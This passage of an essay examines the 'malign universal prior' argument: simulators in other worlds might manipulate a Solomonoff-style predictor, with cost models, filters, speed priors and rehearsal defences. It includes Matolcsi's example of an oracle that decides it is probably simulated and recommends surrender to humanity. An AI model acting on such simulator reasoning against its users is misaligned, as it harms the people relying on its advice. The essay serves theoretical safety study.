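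The number of bits needed to pick out an observer is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A commenter on the post counts about $10^{185}$ of the smallest physically meaningful volumes in the observable universe, so a few hundred bits are enough to specify a place, and a hundred or so more to specify a time. According to a reply, this works only in a classical universe. In a quantum universe one must also specify the branch, meaning the outcomes of all the chance events the observer has seen. Steiner notes that listening to a Geiger counter for a few years could produce $10^8$ bits of such outcomes. Counting branches makes the honest hypothesis far longer, but it also multiplies the users of the prior, since someone who uses it in one branch probably does so in countless others. The prior may therefore hardly ever be used only once in the whole universe, which is the case where manipulators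 have their largest advantage.

Manipulators also face a problem of self-reference. If someone in a world consults the exact prior, that calculation includes the manipulators themselves, so they can't simulate the world to the end. Steiner suggests that they simulate it only up to the first consultation, which is enough to learn what data the target has. For later consultations they could try every possible answer, which would halve their weight in the prior for each bit of the answer. Every other program loses the same weight, so this gives the honest hypothesis no advantage.

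### A trillion copies of the target

Wei Dai's version of the argument avoids the output channel problem. His manipulators build physical copies of the target's world, including its people and instruments, instead of writing messages in their own world. They hide tiny machines in the copies that can interfere at crucial moments. A rule that would find the target's camera in the real world can also find it in a copy.

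Let both worlds have the same laws of physics $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_T$ for the target's world and $I_M$ for the manipulators'. The length of the shortest program for each is then roughly

$$\text{real target: } K(P) + K(I_T \mid P) + K(\text{location of the target})$$

$$\text{one copy: } K(P) + K(I_M \mid P) + K(\text{location of the copy})$$

where $K(I \mid P)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the starting conditions to someone who already knows the laws. The program doesn't have to describe the copying technology or the plan to interfere, because both develop from the starting conditions. If the last two terms are about equal in the two sums, each copy has about the same weight as the real target. A trillion copies together would outweigh it by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits. Wei Dai adds that this works only if civilisations fairly often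 go on to build such copies. If one in a million does, the advantage falls to a million to one.

He also argues that the manipulators' weight doesn't fall over time. After they have interfered in a copy and seen the result, they can stop that copy and use its resources to start a new one from the present state of the real target, who has seen no interference. The target may have gone for centuries without observing anything odd and still have as many copies as before.

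In his 2025 response, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth doesn't accept that a civilisation gets a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one. The disagreement is partly about how the prior treats copies. All the output channels for a given world share a fixed total weight. If most of that weight belongs to channels that read an arbitrary place, more copies mean that more channels read one, and Wei Dai's multiplication works until the copies fill the world. If most of it belongs to channels that single out one special place, extra copies elsewhere add almost nothing. The definition of the universal prior allows both kinds of channel, and nobody has calculated which kind has more weight.

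Wyeth also replies to the claim about time. A hypothesis in which manipulators interfere has to specify when they do so. He suggests that they would choose moments with short descriptions, and few moments have one. Only about two million, for example, can have a description of 20 bits or fewer. Such moments become rare as history goes on, and a target who has passed many of them safely should grow confident that it isn't in a copy of this sort. But this confidence grows very slowly, and it doesn't protect a target whose crucial decision comes early.

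### Obstacles in the manipulators' world

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a reason much like Cohen's: the manipulators also have to specify the target's planet, so they can't save bits by leaving it out. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't assume that its user is a computer or a brain. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and the honest hypothesis, unlike the manipulators, needs extra bits to rule these places out.

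But he thinks this advantage is limited. The manipulators' world produces intelligent life, so a program that specifies its physics needs few additional bits to describe intelligence. An honest program could include the same physics, use the life that evolves there as its definition of intelligence, and then search the target's universe for something similar. It would be only modestly longer than the manipulators' program. Like Cohen's direct program, it would be honest but use much of what makes manipulators efficient. Wyeth therefore concludes that manipulators don't start with a drastic advantage over the alternatives.

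Besides the requirements in the first section, such as life that evolves early and has plenty of computing power, Wyeth lists some that involve other agents. The manipulators may need to coordinate with rivals in other worlds. This is difficult because no computable world contains a device that can compute the exact universal prior, and without one they may struggle to predict one another. The target must also be able to reason about the manipulators for their plans to change its predictions, and it can probably do so only approximately. The target's world should be simple, because a complicated one is hard to find among all the possibilities and would require manipulators to run far more simulations. Wyeth also suspects that caring about what happens in every mathematically possible world is a philosophical mistake, which intelligent agents might avoid.

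He gives no probabilities for these obstacles. If there were six independent ones and a world had a one-in-ten chance of overcoming each, they would reduce the manipulators' weight by about 20 bits. That would decide whether manipulators have much influence if the gap is as small as the revised version of Cohen's table suggests, but it would make little difference if the gap is Christiano's illustrative 400 bits. An obstacle that no world can overcome matters more, because no advantage in simplicity can make up for it. The difficulty of predicting other agents without access to the exact prior could be such an obstacle.

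Wyeth also used to think that this sort of manipulation would not be an error. If the prior implies that its user is probably in a simulation, perhaps the user should believe it. He now thinks it is a flaw that the prior doesn't account for being run on a computer, and that manipulators might exploit this. More precise estimates of program length can't settle whether the manipulation would be an error, because that depends on what a good prior should assume about its user.

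Even the numerical disagreements have no single answer until someone chooses a universal computer. Changing the computer can shift program lengths by far more than the gaps in Cohen's estimates, and the shift may differ between the manipulators' program and the direct program. Two targets who see the same data and differ only in their choice of computer could therefore get opposite results, with manipulators far ahead for one and too weak to matter for the other.

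## Does the cost of manipulation keep agents from trying?

Agents who could mislead a target may decide that doing so would take too many resources. A forum user called X4vier made this case in 2018, in the discussion of a post listed on the index page *Malign Prior Arguments*. Manipulators have to search through all kinds of possible worlds for places where someone uses the universal prior to make a major decision. They may also have to simulate their own world to find out which output channels they could control. X4vier suspects that this takes a lot of computing power and gains them very little influence, because many rivals in similarly simple worlds want different things from the same targets. The agents might prefer to use the computing power for something else they value, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

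Christiano replied that competition between manipulators doesn't protect the prior. When there are few rivals, the prior is mostly free of manipulation and a manipulator gets a lot of influence, so more agents have a reason to start. If there are so many rivals that nobody gets much influence, the prior is already heavily manipulated. He agreed that returns fall as more agents join in, and that this limits how far manipulation can go, but he expected it to stop growing only when manipulators hold a large majority of the probability. X4vier accepted the reply.

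### When the next manipulator stops gaining

The model from the second section shows where this process would end. Suppose that each manipulator gets a part of the prize $V$ equal to its own share of the posterior. With $n$ manipulators, including itself, it receives

$$\frac{Vw}{h + nw}$$

and pays $c$. Another agent will join as long as this amount is larger than $c$. Each newcomer increases the denominator and so reduces what everyone receives, until the amount equals $c$. At that point $h + nw = Vw/c$, which gives

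$$n = \frac{V}{c} - \frac{h}{w}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{hc}{Vw}$$

In the running example, $h/w$ is 1,024. If $V$ is 1,000 times $c$, the first manipulator would receive only 1,000/1,025 of what it spends, so nobody starts. If $V$ is 10,000 times $c$, the first manipulator receives almost ten times what it spends, and others follow until there are 8,976 manipulators and $s$ is about 90%.

| Prize divided by cost, $V/c$ | Number who manipulate, $n$ | Manipulated share, $s$ |
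|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,100 | 76 | 7% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8,976 | 90% |
| 102,400 | 101,376 | 99% |
| 1,049,600 or more | all 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

Cost therefore keeps everyone from manipulating only if the prize, measured in multiples of the cost of an attempt, doesn't exceed the honest hypothesis's advantage over a single manipulator. (A manipulator's own weight also enlarges the total, so the exact limit here is 1,025 and not 1,024.)

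Above this limit the prior deteriorates quickly. Doubling $V/c$ from 1,024 gives manipulators half of the posterior. Only a narrow range of $V/c$ separates a clean prior from a useless one, and since the real value could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, it would be a coincidence if it fell in that range. Christiano's "large majority" is therefore a good guess about what happens once manipulation is worthwhile at all, though the model doesn't guarantee it.

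X4vier was right that each manipulator would get little. When 8,976 agents manipulate, each holds one ten-thousandth of the posterior, and that share is worth exactly as much as the resources the agent used to get it. Together they use up resources worth 90% of $V$ to gain 90% of $V$, so on balance they gain nothing, and the target loses its reliable prior.

The target gains little if the rivals' goals conflict. Suppose that the true next bit is 1, and that half of the 8,976 manipulators want the target to expect a 1 while the other half want it to expect a 0. The honest hypothesis has 10% of the posterior and the manipulators who favour the truth have 45%, so the target gives the truth a probability of 55%, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

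If the manipulators all want the same thing, each has less reason to contribute because it benefits from the others' efforts. A newcomer gains only what its own weight adds to their total share, and this gain shrinks faster as the number of manipulators grows. With $V/c$ at 10,000, entry stops at about 2,176 manipulators, who hold 68% of the posterior. The first manipulator has no one else to rely on, so the threshold below which nobody starts is unchanged.

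Agents in different worlds also can't see whether others manipulate the prior. Each has to estimate how many will, so Christiano's point about falling returns applies to agents' beliefs about the prior as well as to its actual state. If all the agents expected an unmanipulated prior, they would all manipulate it, and almost all would lose by doing so. They can reach the break-even point without observing one another if each manipulates with a probability of about 0.86%. Together they then put as much weight on manipulation as 8,976 agents who always manipulate.

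Christiano's reply assumes that influence is easy to get when the prior is clean, which is true if agents have chosen to leave the prior alone but false if the manipulators are too weak. If every manipulator's program were 30 bits longer than in the running example, $h/w$ would be about a trillion. Nobody would manipulate even for a prize worth a billion times the cost, and the prior would stay clean however many agents changed their minds. For the same reason, the argument from rising returns can't overturn Cohen's estimates by itself. With a large enough reward, every civilisation might decide to influence the prior and deceive its users, but that recovers only the 20 bits he assigned to those decisions. The manipulators would still be 46 bits behind on his original figures, or 31 on his revised ones.

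### Acting with a small probability

Christiano thinks that even a civilisation with better uses for its resources could spare enough to try to manipulate the prior. In his story about a civilisation that discovers its own simple physics, the inhabitants consider trying with a probability of only 1% and otherwise concentrating entirely on other things. This reduces the resources they expect to use by 99%. It also divides the weight they put on manipulation by 100, a loss of $\log_2 100$, or about 7 bits. Christiano doubts that they would want to give up even those 7 bits, but he uses the figure to show how few resources an attempt needs.

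Cohen's shoe example was an answer to this plan. He also objected to its assumptions about agents. Christiano seems to assume that if 1% of what some agents value is influence over other worlds, they will act, with a probability of 1%, as if they valued nothing else. Cohen saw no reason for sensible agents to do this. He thought they would compare the two policies and follow the better one, and he couldn't see how randomizing between the policies could be worth more than both.

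In an ordinary decision, flipping a coin between two options can't be better than both, because its average value lies between theirs. Christiano answered that the target here is reasoning about the whole program, which covers every way the coin could land. The target's prediction therefore depends on the probability that the civilisation manipulates, not on the outcome of any one run. The weight on manipulation is proportional to that probability, but the manipulated share of the posterior isn't, so manipulators who already dominate the posterior can act half as often and lose almost none of their share.

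If an agent of weight $w$ is the only manipulator and acts with probability $p$, its expected gain is

$$V\,\frac{pw}{h + pw} - pc$$

The agent from the second section whose program was 20 bits shorter than the others outweighs the honest hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Suppose an attempt costs this agent as much as full control of the targets is worth, so that $c = V$. If it always manipulates, it gains 99.9% of $V$ at a cost of $V$, which is a small loss. If it never manipulates, it gains nothing. But if it manipulates with a probability of 3%, its average cost is 3% of $V$ and it still has 97% of the posterior, for a net gain of 94% of $V$. A light manipulator acting alone, such as an ordinary agent from the example, can't do this, because its influence falls roughly in proportion to its probability of manipulating, as with Cohen's shoes.

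Randomising also changes what it takes to deter a manipulator. The first small increase in $p$ earns influence at the rate $Vw/h$, and later increases earn less. So if it isn't worth acting with a tiny probability, it isn't worth acting with any probability, and the condition for restraint becomes exactly

$$\frac{V}{c} \le \frac{h}{w}$$

For the light agent, this lowers the limit on $V/c$ only from 1,025 to 1,024. For the heavy agent, a cost of 99.9% of the prize would be enough to deter it without randomising, but with randomising the cost has to be at least 1,024 times the prize.

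The agent can gain in this way only if the target's beliefs respond to its policy. Christiano says this could happen if the civilisation commits itself early enough for the target to reason about the commitment, if it is predictable, or if the target can simulate it. If none of these holds, he says, the civilisation can't influence the target's beliefs, with or without a coin.

### The cost of simulating a target

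Most of $c$ is probably computation. The universal prior doesn't penalise programs for running a long time, but the inhabitants of a simulated world have to run their own computers on resources from that world. Christiano expects the total to be modest. A civilisation could simulate the target's world once, collect the bits from the camera, and broadcast them through many output channels.

Mark Xu gives a related answer in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He describes the computing power needed to predict how others will use the prior as relatively fixed. Since there are many other worlds to influence, manipulators might judge the extra influence worth the computation.

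In the model this works only for manipulators with weight to spare, because a manipulator who aims at more targets has less weight for each. Let $W$ be its total weight, divided equally among $T$ similar targets that are worth $v$ each. The influence it gains is then worth

$$T v \cdot \frac{W/T}{h + W/T} = \frac{vW}{h + W/T}$$

If $W$ is 1,024 times $h$, a single target brings in almost $v$, and 1,024 targets bring in 512 times $v$ from the same research, because the manipulator has half the posterior at each of them. If $W$ is only 1/1,024 of $h$, one target brings in $v/1{,}025$ and any number of targets brings in less than $v/1{,}024$, so adding targets barely helps cover the fixed cost. Broadcasting through more channels helps such a manipulator more, because each additional channel that works adds to $W$.

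Part of the research is finding a simple model of their own physics, which the manipulators need to work out which channels a program might read. Christiano grants that this may be hard in some worlds, but says that even if it is hard in 90% of them, it doesn't matter much unless many separate obstacles each rule out a different 90%. The entry calculation strengthens his point. If nine tenths of the agents in the running example can't manipulate, 104,858 still can, and with $V/c$ at 10,000 only 8,976 will, so the number who manipulate and the damage to the prior stay the same. Even if only one agent in a thousand can manipulate, all 1,049 of them will, and they hold 51% of the posterior.

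They must also search possible worlds for users of the prior. Christiano thinks this is manageable too, although he acknowledged to X4vier that the question is complicated and that his original post hadn't argued for his view. He thinks the hardest part is reproducing a target's history exactly when an exact simulation predicts the data noticeably better than an approximate one but takes far more computing power.

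Small inaccuracies add up in the prior. Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts the next 1,000 bits of the camera's signal perfectly, while a manipulator uses an approximate simulation that takes less compute and gives each of those bits a probability of 99%. The manipulator's weight is multiplied by 0.99 a thousand times, which reduces it to about 1/23,000 of its original value, a loss of 14.5 bits. After 10,000 such bits, the loss is 145 bits. A manipulator that wants to keep its weight through a long record has to simulate whatever the record depends on, which could include the weather, the wear on the camera and the lives of the people who walk past it.

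Xu raises the same difficulty. If a target's use of the prior is very sensitive to precise historical data, manipulators need a very precise simulation, which takes more computation. The need to simulate exact history is the most promising deterrent, because the computation required grows with the length and detail of the target's record, and a cleverer search can't avoid this work.

But Christiano thinks the computation needed for manipulation protects only some targets. A target with the exact universal prior, conditioned on all its real data, would notice every small error in the manipulators' simulation, so he concedes that the exact prior could be benign in that case. No physical agent has the exact prior, however, and one that approximates it can't check whether a simulation reproduces history perfectly any better than the simulators can. The manipulators then need to be only as accurate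 as the target can verify, which may leave realistic targets exposed.

In the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, two participants disagree about whether manipulators can save computing power in this way. One says that any such argument requires a gap: understanding the prior well enough to control its users must take less computing power than using it. This participant allows that the gap may exist but would find that very interesting. The other replies that such gaps are extremely common, since the same problem nearly always has a range of algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency, but agrees that a manipulating hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the target does. Manipulators therefore could not succeed against a target who already uses the most efficient method available, but the target would have to know that no better method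 exists.

### What cost would be high enough?

Even if the resources required deter the average agent from attempting manipulation, agents in worlds with more resources may still try. Christiano remarks that it doesn't matter whether inhabitants of small worlds have the resources to simulate a target, as long as some inhabitants of very large worlds take an interest in small ones. He suggests considering something like the largest 1% of the worlds in the prior.

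Suppose that in the running example $V/c$ is 500 for 99% of the agents and 50,000 for the remaining 1%, because they have far more computing power. The 99% leave the prior alone, but the other 10,486 agents all manipulate it. Each of them receives more than four times what it spends, and together they hold 91% of the posterior.

Deterrence is even harder when agents have unequal weight. Once the heavy agent with the shorter program manipulates with full effort, its weight leaves so little of the posterior for others that ordinary agents would join it only if the prize were more than a million times the cost. When the prize is only 10,000 times the cost, all of the ordinary agents, more than a million of them, stay out, but the target's prior is still 99.9% false.

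Some targets are safer because manipulators have little to gain from them. In a discussion of Christiano's story, a commenter asked whether targets could protect themselves by waiting for more data before they act. The reply was that manipulators can also wait, and that waiting probably takes fewer resources than the target needs to gather data. But if a target makes only small decisions whose consequences it can survive, manipulators have no critical prediction worth waiting for. Each harmful prediction lowers the manipulators' probability, which keeps the total harm within a reasonable limit. For this target $V$ is low, and even a moderate cost might be enough to deter manipulation.

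A target with more at stake could try to raise the cost. Xu discusses a version of the prior in which very precise historical data determine which universal computer the target uses. Manipulators would have to simulate that history in detail to learn which version of the prior they faced. If they couldn't, they would lose the advantage of concentrating on versions that favour their own world, which Xu estimates at a factor of between a million and a billion. In the running example, losing a factor of a million would raise $h/w$ from 1,024 to about a billion, so a prize of 10,000 times the cost would no longer be enough to make anyone try.

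This method is compatible with a no-manipulation equilibrium, because the target would still be using a universal prior with no rule against manipulators. But the honest hypothesis may need a longer program on a computer picked by historical accident than on one chosen carefully, and the target may make more errors before it learns to predict well. Xu also warns that precise history may not be difficult to simulate in every world, and that manipulators in different worlds might coordinate to cover the versions that no single one of them could predict. A world with enough computing power could simulate the history, learn which computer the target had picked, and recover the whole advantage.

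## Would a target do better to filter the prior?

In the running example, a prize of 10,000 times the cost attracts so many manipulators that they hold 90% of the posterior. A target that expects this will look for a filter, and a no-manipulation equilibrium fails if targets prefer to filter. But to filter, the target has to find a rule, apply it to hypotheses it can barely examine, and accept that the rule may remove the true hypothesis.

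### Excluding simulations

The most direct filter gives no weight to any hypothesis in which the target's data come from a simulation. Kosoy calls this an "atheist prior" in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. An AI's designers might build one if they knew enough about which other universes exist and who runs simulations in them, but Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice.

The same difficulty came up in an early forum discussion of Christiano's argument. One commenter worried about an AI that learns its goals by observing a person. If the AI thinks a powerful agent is probably simulating it, it may conclude that the person is a fake whose goals are whatever that agent wants. Another commenter asked why the AI couldn't disregard such agents, and whether it had to use the "unfiltered universal prior" to learn someone's goals. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify the filter,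 and the questioner agreed that they had overlooked this.

Such a filter is hard to specify. A rule that removes every program whose world contains agents with goals also removes the honest hypothesis, because the target is such an agent. A rule that removes programs in which agents control the output also removes the honest hypothesis if the target wants to predict what a person will write, because that person controls the output. The rule has to single out agents who intend to mislead, but these agents have told only the truth before the critical prediction.

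The target also needs a prior to judge what others intend. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that hypotheses with manipulators look like ordinary beliefs about the world to the agent who holds them, not like an invasion. So when a target tries to work out which of its beliefs come from manipulators, its answer may itself be manipulated.

Even a well-specified filter could be wrong, since the target may be in a simulation. In a separate discussion, one writer proposed judging an AI's predictions by what happens on Earth if Earth is not simulated. A critic objected that designers shouldn't make an AI assume something they think might be false. The writer replied that such an AI could still express doubt, because if it learned to imitate a person who thinks they may be in a simulation, it would reproduce that person's uncertainty.

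Some manipulators would also get past the filter because, like Wei Dai's, they build physical copies, which a rule against simulations doesn't cover. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post that examines several possible filters, calls such copies "zoos".

### Building in the anthropic update

Manipulators get much of their advantage from the anthropic update, and a target could build the same update into its own prior. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests letting every hypothesis refer to the target's source code using almost no bits. A program can then find the target by searching for a place where that code is running. The target could also supply a model of physics that hypotheses can refer to using almost no bits.

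Suppose 40 of the honest hypothesis's 100 bits are the address, and a 5-bit instruction to search for the code replaces them. The honest hypothesis then has 65 bits. A 90-bit rival, which used to lead by 1,024 to 1, is now behind by 25 bits, or about 34 million to 1, as long as it can't use the code to shorten its own program.

The commenter admits that the update is tricky to define. It also lets manipulators use a new strategy, which the post calls simulation warfare. Civilisations elsewhere could guess what data the target has seen and build many predictors that receive the same data, followed by bits the builders choose. A prior with the anthropic update treats the target as equally likely to be any of the predictors that have seen these data. If there are a thousand imitations for each real predictor, the target gives itself a 1 in 1,001 chance of being real. The update removes the advantage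 of a short description, but manipulators can still benefit from large numbers, as Wei Dai's manipulators do.

The target could respond by weighting each predictor by how much depends on its decisions. If a real target's decision affects a whole galaxy and each copy's decision affects a quadrillionth as much, a trillion copies together have a thousandth of the real target's weight. But the target would then have to know which parts of the universe matter before learning anything about it. Manipulators could exploit any mistake, for instance by giving their zoos control of a worthless region that the target's formula overrates. The post is pessimistic about finding the right formula in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

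A commenter replies that no separate formula is needed. An agent with the right goals will act as if it is the real one, because that is where its choices have the largest effect. But if the agent has to learn those goals by predicting a teacher's behaviour, manipulators can corrupt the goals by falsifying the predictions.

### Penalising slow programs

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior gives less weight to programs that run longer. In a simple version, a program of $L$ bits that runs for $t$ steps gets the weight $2^{-L}/t$, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

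Suppose the manipulators' 90-bit program needs $2^{200}$ steps, which brings its total to 290 bits. The honest hypothesis also simulates a universe. If it needs as many steps, its total is 300 bits, which is still 10 more than the manipulators' program. The penalty does help a program that models only the camera and its surroundings. Such a program might have 150 bits and need $2^{60}$ steps, for a total of 210 bits, which is 80 fewer than the manipulators' program.

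This protection reduces the target's accuracy, because a local model leaves things out. If the model gives each true bit a probability of 99% while the manipulators predict perfectly, it loses 14.5 bits for every thousand predictions, which uses up its 80-bit lead after about 5,500 predictions.

Manipulation may also survive the penalty because a hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the manipulators' world in full. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a program could instead reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, which might take little code and little time. A commenter asks how such a program could work out what the zookeepers want the target to see without simulating them. Nobody in the discussion settles this. The question resembles the dispute in the previous section about whether manipulators can understand the prior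 with less computing power than the target needs to use it.

A harsher penalty might work better. The post credits Christiano with observing that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and weight sharing means using the same numbers in several parts of the calculation. Without it, every step needs its own numbers, so a long calculation needs an enormous description, which rules out simulating a civilisation. But this also rules out any honest hypothesis that applies one simple law many times, which is how physics seems to work.

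### Waiting for more data

A target can also keep the unfiltered prior and wait, because the prior's total error is bounded. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states this bound as a maximum number of wrong predictions. Waiting eliminates manipulators who predict carelessly. It also makes an unlucky choice of universal computer matter less, since priors built on different computers converge with more data, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. But a target that waits loses whatever it could have gained by acting sooner.

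Filtering doesn't eliminate manipulators who predict perfectly until the critical moment. One reviewer of Xu's post argued that enough data must remove the problem, though nobody can compute how much is enough. Another commenter answered that manipulators can save their false predictions for important decisions on which the target gets no feedback. The target then never learns of the mistake, or learns too late to recover. But this commenter agreed that manipulation would hardly matter to a target who gets feedback on every important decision in time to correct it.

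The reviewer thought the target could also get feedback beforehand. If the target can tell which answers are right in every kind of case a manipulator could recognise, it can use such cases to expose manipulators before relying on them. The reply was that the target must also find those cases in advance, or it may meet the first one when it makes the real decision.

In the running model, rehearsals could be very effective. Suppose a target mixes one real decision with 99 rehearsals whose answers it can check, and manipulators can't tell them apart. A manipulator's first false prediction then has only a 1% chance of hitting the real decision, and if it comes in a rehearsal, the manipulator's program is eliminated. This lowers the expected prize from 10,000 times the cost to 100 times, well below the 1,024 times at which anyone would start manipulating. The target can do all this without filtering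 the prior. But manipulators who simulate the target's world in detail can probably see which decisions are real, and they will tell the truth in every rehearsal.

A more cautious target could refuse to act whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. The commenter who proposed the free source code wanted to combine it with such a rule, so that the target relies only on periods for which the honest and manipulative hypotheses make the same predictions. In the example with a single 90-bit rival, the honest hypothesis still has about 0.1% of the posterior, so a target who acts only if every hypothesis with at least a millionth of the posterior agrees would hold back.

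The rule fails if the honest hypothesis is too far behind. In a related discussion, one participant put the practical limit at about 30 bits, where manipulators hold more than 99.9999999% of the posterior. A low threshold also lets many false hypotheses block a decision, so manipulators who want the target to do nothing can succeed just by disagreeing.

### An argument without the universal prior

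All these measures adjust or supplement the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the problem can arise without that prior. In his example, humanity has a territorial dispute with aliens and asks an oracle for advice. People ask how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

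By ordinary reasoning, war would satisfy the president more. But the oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common than human values among civilisations that run simulations. It concludes that in most simulations the president will appear to disapprove of war and approve of surrender, because the simulators want oracles elsewhere to recommend surrender. It therefore answers that surrender is more likely to please the president. The oracle honestly reports what it expects to observe, but its answer leads humanity to lose its territory.

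These simulators have influence because they run many simulations, so they can live in a universe like the target's and don't need a simple universe or a convenient output channel. Matolcsi's account uses the universal prior only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so the oracle needs a way to weight them before it can determine which kind is more common. In Christiano's version, the manipulators may run just one simulation, in a place with a very short description.

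Changing the prior therefore does little to protect the target from Matolcsi's simulators. They and the target have the same physical laws, so a different universal computer changes the length of those laws by the same amount for both. A speed prior penalises the simulators only for the extra time they need. If they appear a hundred times later in their universe's history than the target does in its own, they lose about 7 bits. If they then run a million copies and each copy counts fully, they gain 20 bits and still outweigh the target by 10,000 to 1. A filter against simulations would work, but the target would again have to specify it.

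Matolcsi proposes changing how people use predictions. He thinks their main mistake was asking for probabilities when they cared about expected value, which weights each possibility by how much is at stake in it. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, and each simulated decision affects a trillionth as much as a real one. The oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, but the real decision still matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined. People who care about the total effect should therefore act as though the decision is real.

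Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation, but he wouldn't bet \$100 on seeing a message of thanks from the simulators, because money is worth little to someone whose world is about to end. This method doesn't change the probabilities, so it isn't a filter. It works best for agents who care about large-scale consequences. Matolcsi has no good answer for selfish agents, who may care as much about a simulated life as about a real one.

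Commenters questioned whether the oracle could know what the simulators want. If every goal is as likely as its opposite, they argued, the simulators have no influence. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would welcome a decision to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators in general want and then serves them. He also thinks a superintelligence could learn something about the distribution of their values, and a slight imbalance is enough for his argument. One critic doubted that even an agent with unlimited computing power could learn this. Another commenter suggested building an oracle whose goal is to be accurate for its makers in the real world, so that its performance in simulations doesn't matter to it. Matolcsi expects none of this to matter in practice any time soon.

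### How many targets would filter?

Suppose that some filter does work, and that a fraction $f$ of targets use it. If all targets are equally valuable and manipulators can't tell who filters, the prize falls from $V$ to $(1-f)V$. With $V/c$ at 10,000 and $h/w$ at 1,024, the entry condition from the previous section fails once

$$(1-f) \times 10{,}000 \le 1{,}024$$

which means that manipulation stops when about 90% of targets filter. But those who filter are then paying for nothing, and if enough of them stop, manipulators return.

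To find where this settles, let $k$ be the cost of the filter and $D$ what full manipulation would cost a target, and suppose that the actual harm is proportional to the manipulated share $s$. An unfiltered target expects to lose $sD$, so it prefers to filter if $s$ is larger than $k/D$ and prefers not to if $s$ is smaller. The numbers stop changing when $s = k/D$. Substituting $(1-f)V$ for $V$ in the earlier formula for $s$ gives

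$$1 - \frac{hc}{(1-f)Vw} = \frac{k}{D}, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{hc/(Vw)}{1 - k/D}$$

If a target loses a tenth as much from filtering as it would from full manipulation, the outcome is a mixture on both sides. Then $f$ is $1 - 0.1024/0.9$, or about 89%, about 114 agents manipulate, and $s$ is 10%.

| Cost of filtering, $k/D$ | Targets who filter, $f$ | Number who manipulate, $n$ | Manipulated share, $s$ |
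|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.7% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 89.7% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 114 | 10% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 1,024 | 50% |
| 90% or more | 0% | 8,976 | 90% |

If a better filter reduces the loss from filtering, $k$, from 10% of $D$ to 0.1%, the fraction of targets who filter rises by only about one percentage point, but the manipulated share falls by a factor of 100. Targets who filter lose $k$, and the others lose the same amount on average through manipulation. Under universal restraint, neither group would lose anything.

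An imperfect filter is enough. If it reduces every manipulator's weight by 10 bits, even 8,976 of them together hold less than 1% of a filtered posterior. But the mixture depends on manipulators not knowing who filters. If they know, they can concentrate on the targets that don't. When half the targets filter, the prize is half as large, but each manipulator can put twice the weight on every remaining target. For light manipulators these effects cancel out, so the manipulated share for unfiltered targets stays at about 90% however many others filter. Manipulation then continues until only about one target in 9,000 is unfiltered. Christiano's manipulators, who simulate their targets to learn what data they have, could plausibly also find out who filters.

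If $V/c$ is below 1,024, nobody manipulates even when no one filters, so a target who knows this has no reason to filter. A target who is unsure will filter if it expects a manipulated share larger than $k/D$. When full manipulation would harm the target a thousand times as much as filtering would, an expected share of just over 0.1% is enough, which is roughly the share a lone manipulator holds in the running example. Targets with the most to lose therefore need the strongest assurance that others won't manipulate before they go without a filter, and they are often the ones manipulators most want to influence.

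## Does a target who foresees manipulation remove the reason for it?

A target who expects manipulation can estimate how far manipulators have pushed the prior and correct for that. This can leave the target with accurate beliefs while manipulators carry on as before. The target can instead decide never to do what manipulators want, whatever the prior predicts. This may keep manipulators from starting, but only if they know about the decision.

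### Accurate beliefs, undiminished effort

Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem among managers in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982. Employers can't observe a manager's ability directly. They see his output, the sum of his ability, effort and luck, and set his future pay by how able he seems. This gives him a reason to work harder than his contract requires, so that employers mistake effort for ability. But employers know this, so they subtract the effort they expect from his output before judging his ability.

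Let $m$ be the average manager's ability, $y$ the output and $a^*$ the effort that employers expect. If ability and luck vary equally, employers credit half of any surprise to ability:

$$\text{estimated ability} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y - a^* - m)$$

Suppose that $m$ is 100, that future pay equals estimated ability, and that $a$ units of effort cost the manager $a^2/40$. Each extra unit of effort raises the estimate by half a unit but costs him more than that beyond 10 units, so he stops at 10. Employers expect this, so they subtract 10 from an average manager's output of 110 and correctly estimate his ability at 100. If he stopped making the effort, his output would fall to 100, employers would still subtract 10, and they would put his ability at 95. He would save 2.5 in effort costs but lose 5 in pay. Employers who foresee the effort aren't deceived by it, but he still has a reason to make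 it, because they can't see his actual effort and subtract the amount they expect instead.

A target could try the same correction. In the running example, let one manipulator's weight be 1 unit, so that the honest hypothesis has 1,024. The honest hypothesis treats the next bit as a fair coin flip, with 512 units on each outcome, and 100 manipulators all push for a 0. The unfiltered prior then gives 0 a probability of 612/1,124, or 54.4%. A target who expects 100 manipulators subtracts 100 units from the weight on 0 and gets the right answer, 50%. If the manipulators all stop but the target still subtracts 100 units, the target gives 0 a probability of only 412/924, or 44.6%, so the manipulators have to keep manipulating for the target's beliefs to be accurate.

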